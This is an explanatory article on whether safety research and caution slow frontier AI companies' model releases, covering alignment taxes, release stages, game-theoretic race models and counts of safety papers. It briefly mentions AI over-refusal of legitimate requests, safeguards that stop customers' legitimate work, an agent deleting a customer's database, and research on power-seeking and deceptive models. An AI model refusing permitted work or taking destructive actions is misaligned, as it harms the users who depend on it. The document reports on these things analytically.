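# Safety research, caution and release speed at frontier AI companies

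## What is being compared: safety research, caution and product speed

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. All of them do some safety research, which is technical work to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm through misuse or accident. Alignment is the part of that research concerned with making a model behave as its developers intend. Many people assume that a company that takes safety seriously will release products later than one that does not. This may be right, but a test of it has to specify whether "takes safety seriously" refers to papers or to decisions, and which of at least three measurements "later" refers to.

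### Publishing research and acting with caution

Caution here means a company's readiness to test longer, restrict access, delay or stop because of risk. It does not depend on how much safety research the company publishes. A company can publish an alignment paper every week and still release each model the day its tests finish, or publish almost nothing and keep a model in-house for months. Paper counts also leave out safety work that a company keeps private because the method is commercially useful or the details would help attackers.

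Two kinds of document fall between research and caution. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards; Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A system card is a report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks that the developer publishes with the model. A long system card is good evidence that somebody ran the tests, but much weaker evidence that the company would have delayed the release if the results had been worse.

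Release dates are also an unreliable guide to caution. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing successively more powerful systems to the public, on the grounds that a gradual transition is safer than a sudden one and that developers learn from real use. On that view, releasing a fairly weak model early is itself a safety measure. A late release may have nothing to do with caution, since a failed training run or a shortage of computing power can also delay a launch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic into the right or wrong decision in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

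### Three meanings of speed

"Product speed" can mean several things. Release cadence is the time between a company's successive model releases. Time to release is the time from the end of a model's training to its general availability. Distance from the capability frontier is the gap between a company's best model and the best model anyone offers. A common measure of that gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score.

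Time to release can grow without changing the release cadence. Suppose a company finishes training a model every three months and decides to add two months of testing to each. The first release slips by two months, but after that, models still come out three months apart. Customers get each model two months later than they otherwise would, and counting launches would not reveal the delay.

If the tests take four months and there are only enough staff and computers to test one model at a time, the second model waits a month before its tests begin, the third waits two months, and launches end up four months apart. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has this sort of queue in mind when he calls proposals for compulsory pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers wait for their licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), a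 partisan article, collects his remarks. Whether testing slows the pace of releases therefore depends a good deal on whether several models can be tested at once, which is a matter of staff and computing power as much as of caution.

Alignment researchers have an older vocabulary for these costs. An alignment tax is the loss of capability, time or money that comes from making a model safer. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* marks the two extremes: no tax, in which case there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and a maximum tax, in which alignment costs all of the performance. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the idea up in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

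- A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than an unaligned baseline. Leike suggests measuring it as the extra computing the aligned model needs, while answering, to get back to the old score. If it always has to produce two answers so that the better one can count, the tax is 100%.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for human feedback.
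- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

Only the time-to-deployment tax directly delays release. A performance tax leaves a model further behind the frontier even if it ships on schedule. A development tax takes people and computing away from the next model, so it may slow releases a generation later, when nobody will connect the delay with safety work. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* divides competitiveness in nearly the same way, into performance, cost and date. It rates one safety proposal, training advanced AI systems to have human values, as very competitive on performance, fairly competitive on cost and not very competitive on date. Benchmarks tend to entirely miss one part of the performance tax, over-refusal, in which a model or safeguard rejects legitimate requests.

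### From pretraining to general release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Caution can delay the start of this stage. Anthropic, for example, postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

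In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks. Much alignment work happens around this stage, so the work that makes a model safe overlaps with the work that makes it useful. For early chat assistants, Leike lists the steps as collecting prompts and example answers, training the model on the examples, collecting human comparisons between answers, training a second "reward" model on those comparisons, running RL, and having people evaluate the result. Each step needs debugging. The process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time Leike wrote, reusable code and data had cut it to about three. Practice can evidently shorten the process, though Leike expected more capable models to need new methods at some point.

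Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before reinforcement learning (RL) runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully. He also said that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused mainly on finished models, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported.

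Developers and outside experts then test the model for dangerous capabilities and attack its safeguards to see whether they hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing GPT-6 Astra with automated benchmarks and with expert-led trials in which the model tried to break into a well-defended browser and operating system. If a test reveals a problem, the developer may train the model further, so the end of training, from which time to release is measured, is not always a definite point.

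Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before the public has access. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A company may then release the model only to selected customers or testers. OpenAI did this with Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions, and told Fortune (2026) that it would widen access once it was confident in the model's "calibration". General release comes last, and even then safeguards can pause or stop a customer's legitimate work.

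The stage at which a delay falls decides which measure of speed will register it.

| Where the delay falls | Time to release | Release cadence | Distance from the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before pretraining, or during RL | No change | One longer gap, unless updates to older models fill it | Grows if rivals keep releasing |
| Testing or internal deployment | Longer | One longer gap; a lasting change if models queue | Grows if rivals keep releasing |
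| Restricted release | Longer | Depends on whether the restricted launch counts as a release | Grows for the public, not for the selected customers |

The top row matters more than it used to because several of the newest precautions come before training ends. According to the summary in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), the law that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 would similarly require a risk assessment of every frontier model when its training or internal use begins. A researcher who measured only time to release would miss these delays.

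Some caution takes no calendar time, or takes time that doesn't affect a model's release date. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that one OpenAI monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Caution can also slow products without slowing models. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

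### Competing accounts of how caution and speed relate

People who follow these companies have several competing accounts of what to expect. The accounts can overlap, and some people hold two.

The simplest explanation is that caution slows companies down. In an essay on 30 November 2026, OpenAI said that pausing work on its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it asked for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not lose out (summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). In August it had already written that stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Sacks agrees that caution slows companies down, but concludes that nobody should impose such burdens by law. If this explanation is right, the models with the heaviest safeguards within one company should take longest to come out, and a company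 should fall further behind its rivals after a longer pause than after a shorter one.

Others think that safety work improves the product. Leike calls this a negative tax. His example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained for alignment. People preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the unaligned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* described trustworthy models as essential to better products. If this view is right, safety training should win customers in direct comparisons, and companies should adopt it without outside pressure. The view looks more plausible for reliability than for, say, safeguards against bioweapons, which bring no noticeable benefit to an ordinary customer.

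Anthropic's own strategy, which it calls the race to the top, draws on both ideas. The claim is that when a careful company succeeds, its rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, described the aim as showing that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how this should work. Other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. Good practices also attract recruits, and he asks those who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Published risk analyses should also improve public oversight. He states explicitly that "race to the top" does not mean rushing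 to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy the race for capability along with the race for safety, which he considers not worth it if even the best practices are inadequate. On the forum LessWrong, *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition can push companies to fix untrustworthy models but points out that this does not make every developer adopt safe enough practices. The distinctive prediction of a race to the top is that a practice should appear at one company and then at its rivals. Successful imitation would shrink the differences between companies, so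 a comparison would find little even if the whole industry had changed.

A more pessimistic view is that competition erodes caution until cautious companies no longer lag behind. Leike argued that companies in a highly competitive market cannot accept significant alignment taxes unless somebody enforces universal standards, and that even a 10% performance tax might be too much. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race they now cite as their excuse, because they did not push to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Journalists have reported possible evidence for this view. AI News drew attention to a clause in OpenAI's framework about responding to competitors, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported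 in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model without meeting an earlier promise, which the company called outdated. Release dates alone cannot distinguish this view from the idea that safety helps the product, since neither predicts that cautious companies will lag, but the timing of policy changes can. If competition is eroding caution, companies would loosen their commitments shortly before those commitments would have delayed a launch, or soon after a rival pulls ahead.

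Greater resources, meaning money, computing power and staff, may also lead a company both to publish more safety research and to ship faster, without either causing the other. Few writers defend this as a thesis of its own, but its parts are familiar. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, sets out the argument that a place at the frontier lets Anthropic hire the best alignment researchers and gives it credibility on policy. He also notes that its revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) went from nothing to roughly $10 billion within three years. Leike observed that the higher cost of a larger model justifies a larger team to align it. If resources explain both, any link between safety research and speed should mostly disappear when companies with similar resources are compared.

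Finally, some people regard announced caution as partly publicity or regulatory strategy. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was shaping rules to protect established companies. He has also suggested that safety concerns protect Anthropic's business from openly downloadable models, which Amodei denies, according to Quartz (2026). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees Anthropic's proposal for a pause as part of a broader strategy of defence work, cybersecurity and policy advocacy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed pretraining, that its products kept shipping, and that the chief executive's essay on the delay appeared eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The article still accepts that Anthropic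 moved something, because the company had disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. If publicity is the main motive, announced delays should affect stages that outsiders cannot observe, spare the products that earn money, and cluster around stock listings and legislative fights. A costly delay that a company kept quiet about would be hard to explain as publicity.

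## Economic models of the trade-off between safety and speed

A formal model can show which assumptions must hold for caution to put a company at a disadvantage, and whether that disadvantage remains when one of them changes. People who disagree about caution and speed often disagree about these assumptions, such as whether rivals slow down when one company does, or how much a lead is worth. A formal model contains no data about Anthropic or OpenAI, so it cannot show which of them releases AI models later.

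Much of this literature goes back to *Racing to the precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each developer makes a single decision about safety, so it cannot respond if a rival slows down. The reward for finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Economists have since built richer models, most of them in 2026. These appear in preprints and working papers, and their parameters are largely assumed rather than estimated from company records, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size.

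### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to, a question that Amodei's call to pace the frontier had just raised. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its accumulated speed, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

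There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives if it has not already. The hazard never falls as the frontier advances, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB) at each moment. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

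Suppose the threshold rises by 0.6 a month and both firms start level with it. If both race, after 10 months they have a capability of 10 and the threshold is at 6, so the frontier is 4 units above the threshold. If one firm instead slows to 0.6 a month to match the threshold, it has a capability of 6 after 10 months, but its rival still has 10. The frontier is therefore still 4 units above the threshold, both firms face the same hazard as when both raced, and the careful firm is 4 units behind. The logarithm of its profit is 4α lower than if it had raced, and the logarithm of its rival's profit is 4β higher. The gap between the frontier and the threshold disappears only if both firms slow to 0.6.

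The argument that a company slowing down alone loses its position without reducing the shared danger holds only under certain conditions. Its rival must be at least level with it and keep going regardless, and the danger must come only from the most capable model in existence. If every company's models add some danger, a company that slows down removes its own contribution even when it is behind.

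A firm that is strictly ahead is in a different situation, because it sets the frontier. When it slows, the hazard falls, at least until the other firm catches up. Whether slowing then pays depends on what happens next, and Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. They summarise the danger as an "effective hazard": the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Writing g for the speed of safety, they find three ranges:

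- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint slowing from a level start is not.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and slowing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, slowing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With g at 0.6, α at 2 and β at 1, the boundaries are 0.4 and 0.8. The lower boundary arises because a firm that races forever from a level start determines the frontier by itself, so it faces the same risk as if both firms raced and earns at least as much as it would then. When racing together is worth more to the firms than slowing together, either firm can therefore secure at least the payoff from racing together, whatever the other does, so neither will stay slow.

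In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The firm that slows earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, against 0.3448 if it races throughout, a loss of about 1.5%. A firm that only maximises profit would reject even this small loss, but one that also cared about harm to others would slow down more readily. Fudenberg and Koh leave such firms out of the model, although Anthropic claims to be one.

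When slowing succeeds, the leader waits at the threshold, the follower races until it is level, and then both advance at the pace of safety. The leader therefore looks careful and the follower reckless, even though their preferences are identical. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave in a similar way. Participants in pairs chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and the maximum private risk varied across three treatments. Unsafe choices followed the state of the race, not the level of risk or the participants' own attitudes to risk. The idealised game differs greatly from decision-making at a company, and its risk was private, whereas a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model hits both firms. But if companies behave like this, a comparison between them could easily get the causation backwards,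 because being ahead would make a company cautious.

### Secrecy and faster safety research

In an extension of the model, a firm keeps each new system internal for a fixed time before making it public, so it can race unseen during that time. If safety advances at 0.6 and the lag is five months, the firm gains 2 units of capability before its rival notices. In the middle range of hazards, joint slowing can last only if the lag is short enough and the hazard's ceiling is low enough.

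Longer internal testing is a common form of caution, but it also hides a model's capabilities from rivals for longer, unless the company discloses them in some other way. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, for instance from the testing organisation METR, could shorten this delay without an earlier release.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all widen the range in which slowing is an equilibrium. But faster safety progress never completely removes the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm (Fudenberg and Koh show this for a hazard that grows in proportion to the gap). Firms that slow down advance at exactly the speed of safety, so better safety research lets them develop products faster. If firms are already racing at full speed, it changes the risk but not their speed.

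### The number of companies and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between safety and speed. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Safety work delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

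Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. If that is right, a company that sincerely warns of disaster may still build as fast as it can, so its speed is poor evidence that its warnings are insincere.

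According to the same account, rivals should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously. This is more hopeful than the example with two evenly matched firms, where the rival carried on. The difference is that the commitment here is convincing. A voluntary policy that a company can rewrite when a rival pulls ahead would not seem to be convincing.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the market is below the critical size, it also lowers the risk, because firms can afford to spend more on safety as well as capability. Above that size, it raises the risk. The model therefore gives formal support to the idea that resources explain both more safety work and faster progress, provided there are few enough competitors.

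### How much a lead is worth

In a set of related papers, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its growing computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, starting at 50%, 5% and 45%. The papers cover a "takeoff" period, which begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan presents them as a scenario. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output.

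*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this set-up to three competing companies. Each chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies those odds by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals therefore wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

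Gan then calculates how much cumulative hazard one more month of delay must remove to be acceptable. For an industry under a common rule, the figure is 0.25 percentage points, just enough to compensate for waiting. A company on its own requires 8.3 points: 0.25 for waiting, another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 because it might lose the prize.

| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
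| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Early arrival no longer affects the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A lead matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| A lead matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

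The contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the extra risk if Gan removes the contest first, but 39% if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds. Gan also inferred the value of a lead rather than measuring it, by assuming that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research and solving for the value that would make them do so. As the table shows, the results are very sensitive to that value.

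The calibration fails if the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Impatience alone would then push companies to use more than half their computing power, so no value of a lead could make them settle on half. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites elsewhere give median risks of 5% to 10%. The surveys don't describe quite the same event, but somebody who holds the typical researcher's view could not use this calibration to show that fear of losing the lead drives the race.

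The models may also overstate the lasting damage from a delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all firms have the same maximum speed, so a firm that has fallen behind can never catch a rival that keeps racing. A real company might catch up by buying more computing power, hiring a rival's staff or copying its methods. In Gan's papers, a slower company's computing power continues to grow, so the company has more of it when it reaches the later stages. Halving its research share delays the end of takeoff from 18 months to 22.1 months, compared with 36 months if the delay were proportional.

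In Gan's model, how rivals respond to one careful company depends on the ratio of the prize to the value that each company keeps whether or not it wins. With three companies, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the ratio is above three and speed up if it is below three. Gan's baseline ratio is exactly three, so rivals don't change their speed. They slow part of the way after a larger act of restraint, but one company's restraint still achieves much less than a common rule. Nobody has measured the ratio, so theory alone can't settle whether rivals would slow down or speed up.

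Safety research can speed up the race in this model. Gan makes safety research 25% more productive, which would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept their pace. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. A rule that every company must devote 25% of its computing power to safety has a similar effect. Capability research rises to take the remaining 75%, leaving none for customers, although the risk still falls, to 53.6%. An outsider who looked only at safety budgets and development speed would see both rise and might conclude that safety work has no commercial cost.

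Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out. If they published only safety research, each would keep its capability lead and its reason to race.

### Where extra safety research comes from

According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company can do more safety research without delaying any model if it takes the extra computing power from customers, who receive less service in the meantime. If it takes the computing power from capability research instead, each percentage point taken delays the end of takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days.

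If customers gave up 11.5% of the value of their services during takeoff, the safety share could be held constant at 14.8%, nearly three times the starting share. A version of this plan that does more of the safety work early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a milder assumption. Release cadence and time to release would not change, but customers would face tighter usage limits, slower responses or higher prices.

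Gan compares two sources of computing power for safety research, customers and capability research, by how much hazard each removes per unit of lost customer service. A unit of computing power taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to build up before each new capability. But it also delays the end of development, when the computing power used for development can go to customers. If customers can use all of that computing power immediately, taking from them removes 0.084 of hazard per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for capability research. If they can use none of it, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111, making it the better source.

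The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64% of computing power. An additional percentage point then affects the pace of development less, so capability research becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it frees. Gan infers from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing is not for serving paying customers, although some of that must go to uses other than capability research.

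This comparison is made from the viewpoint of a regulator who wants to reduce risk, and it leaves out the company's own aims. A company that fears losing its lead would have a reason to take the computing power from customers, even where taking it from capability research would sacrifice less.

### The productivity of safety research

Slowing down reduces risk only if people use the time to learn something that makes later models safer. Nobody has measured how much they learn. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats the productivity of that time as the central unknown and asks how high it must be for a regulator to promise limits on both monthly danger and delay.

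In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows if researchers had no safety knowledge. To bring it under the limit, they must halve the danger about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety and Gan's assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17.2 months. The regulator allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed value, no policy can meet both the danger limit and the 30-month deadline.

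That minimum leaves no computing power for building the model itself. Gan therefore constructs a workable policy called "learn-then-replay". The company devotes all its computing power to safety for one year, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research that once needed half of it needs only an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value, 21% above the minimum. Most of the difference arises because training a stronger model is itself dangerous, which requires roughly one more halving.

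At that level of productivity, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. It also gives customers nothing for 30 months, which no company could survive without outside support. If productivity reaches the full assumed value, customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service under the version with the smallest loss, which needs 7.5 months of learning.

There is little evidence for the assumed productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of independent risk assessments would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and worked backwards to estimate that a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. In the model, half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because staff learn from models already in use. Doubling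 the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If this is roughly right, a company's safety budget is a weak guide to how fast it makes its models safer.

If productivity is much lower than assumed, slowing down can increase the danger. A slower company spends more months operating each risky model, and it needs to learn enough in that time to offset the added risk. In the paper on funding sources, Gan finds that slowing capability research raises total danger once productivity falls below about 16% of the assumed value.

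### Safety progress that depends on capability

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whether companies race or pause. There are good reasons to doubt this. OpenAI has argued that developers learn about safety by releasing models, and Amodei believes that current models help safety researchers get much more done.

Suppose instead that, in the earlier example, safety advances only when capability does, always at 0.6 times its speed. Two racing firms reach a capability of 10 after 10 months and are then 4 units above the threshold. If both go at half speed, they take 20 months to reach 10 and are still 4 units above it. If the hazard is proportional to the gap, their total exposure doubles because they spend twice as long in danger. Slowing down would therefore increase the risk even if the firms cooperated perfectly.

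The truth is probably somewhere between complete independence and this extreme. Gan tests a moderate case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. A year-long pause still works best at the very beginning, because knowledge gained early protects everything that follows. Waiting helps noticeably only if half the early knowledge also goes out of date. The best time to pause then moves to the tenth month, and the remaining risk is 27% instead of 30%. This gain is small, so the case for early caution holds even if safety research depends a fair amount on capability.

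Safety research can also improve capability, as the InstructGPT example suggests. None of the racing models represents this well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit depends only on capability, and in Gan's, income from customers does not affect companies' choices. Customers cannot reward a company for being trustworthy in either model, so neither can be used to test whether safety increases sales.

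*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite assumption. Once AI agents can do work very cheaply, the scarce resource is the ability to check the work and take responsibility for it. A company with better oversight has fewer costly failures and pays less for capital and insurance, so it can expand faster than rivals with similar models. The argument is about companies that use AI agents, as frontier developers do on a large scale in their own research.

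The conclusions differ largely because the losses fall on different people. When an agent deletes a customer's database, the company that supplied or used it may have to pay, so preventing the failure can save it money and let it move faster. When a disaster would ruin every company, one that delays a release to reduce the risk bears the whole cost of the delay but receives only part of the benefit. A company can face both situations at once, and may have good commercial reasons to invest heavily in reliability while underinvesting in protection against catastrophe.

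## Counts of safety papers, staff and compute at each company

Gan's model starts with a company that gives 5% of its computing power to safety research. Outsiders can't easily check whether this is realistic, because the big developers don't disclose even how many people they have working on safety. Researchers and journalists therefore mostly count published papers. Any claim that companies with more safety research release products faster or more slowly depends on such a count. The counts disagree about which companies do more safety research, and much of the disagreement comes from counting rules that look like technicalities.

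### What counts as a safety paper

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers, in nine research approaches, that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The count covers technical research that could help to build AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. It excludes work on correcting models after release and on technical tools for governing AI. A paper counted as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation.

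| Approach | Aim of the research | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Improve a model's worst behaviour on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Find out whether a system has dangerous capabilities | 9 |
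| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce any tendency to acquire power | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Make a model worse at certain dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple cases of deception or similar behaviour and try remedies on them | 1 |

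Two more categories, on interactions between AI systems and on controlling models that may be misaligned, had no papers at all.

The first edition of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* included 61 papers. The corrected edition, finished on 25 September 2024, includes 80, an increase of 31%. The code that collected papers from a preprint server had wrongly excluded some relevant ones. The papers covered eight of the eleven categories in the first edition and nine in the corrected one. Since one bug excluded almost a quarter of the papers, small differences between companies in a count like this don't deserve much weight.

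Large differences between companies are safer to rely on than small ones. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although their table lists 19 (the 17 may be left over from the first edition). Even if other companies wrote the two extra papers, Anthropic produced nearly two thirds of the total.

The largest category, training on human feedback, complicates any comparison with product speed. It began as a safety technique, but Delaney and colleagues think its main commercial benefit is making models much more helpful. They expect companies to prefer versions that bring quick benefits over speculative ones, such as having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Interpretability may also help engineers design better models, and preparing a model for a dangerous-capability test can show them how to make it more capable. A count of safety papers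 is therefore partly a count of product research. A company that publishes many of them might release products faster because of that research, even if its work on catastrophic risk slowed it down. Research on power-seeking is closer to what people mean when they expect safety to hurt a company's business, since some remedies would limit what a system can do and so reduce its value, but only three of the 80 papers were about it.

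Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) define safety research much more broadly. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they found 1,178 "safety and reliability" papers among 9,439 on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or similar output). The category includes bias, privacy, policy and the effects of products on users, as well as alignment. Their sample covers January 2020 to March 2025 and includes papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "fairness" and "benchmarking", which removed about half the papers. They then used an OpenAI language model to check the rest and removed about two thirds of those. Only 383 of the 1,178 papers came from the companies.

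Companies' own labels are even looser. The *Safety* section of OpenAI's news site lists new protections for teenagers, an update on preventing violence, and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI tags as a product. A count of safety research based on that section would include any product launch listed there.

### Credit for papers and citations

Most papers have authors from several institutions, so a count by company also needs a rule for dividing credit. Strauss and colleagues divide each paper in proportion to its authors' affiliations, so if two of four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half of the paper and half of its citations. Among the companies, Google DeepMind then has the most safety and reliability papers, followed by Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic has the most citations, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta.

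OpenAI's rise from fourth to second fits its general pattern of publishing few papers but having them cited often. Its generative AI papers, including those not about safety, average 278 citations, compared with 131 for Anthropic's and 72 for Google DeepMind's. Citations measure influence on other researchers, which may matter more to a "race to the top" than the number of papers, but they are a poor measure of how much work a company put in.

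Anthropic ranks first in citations only because of a gap in the data. Strauss and colleagues note that their dataset seems to lack the main InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Adding it would put OpenAI first, because Anthropic's papers on all subjects have 8,127 citations in total. InstructGPT is also the standard example of alignment work that made a product better, so first place depends on a paper that is as much about product quality as about safety.

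The data also come from different sources for different companies. Strauss and colleagues used OpenAlex, an open database of research, for most institutions. It contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research, including blog posts, from the companies' websites. They did not do the same for Meta, and they acknowledge that this probably understates what companies contribute. Meta's last place is therefore not good evidence that it does the least safety research.

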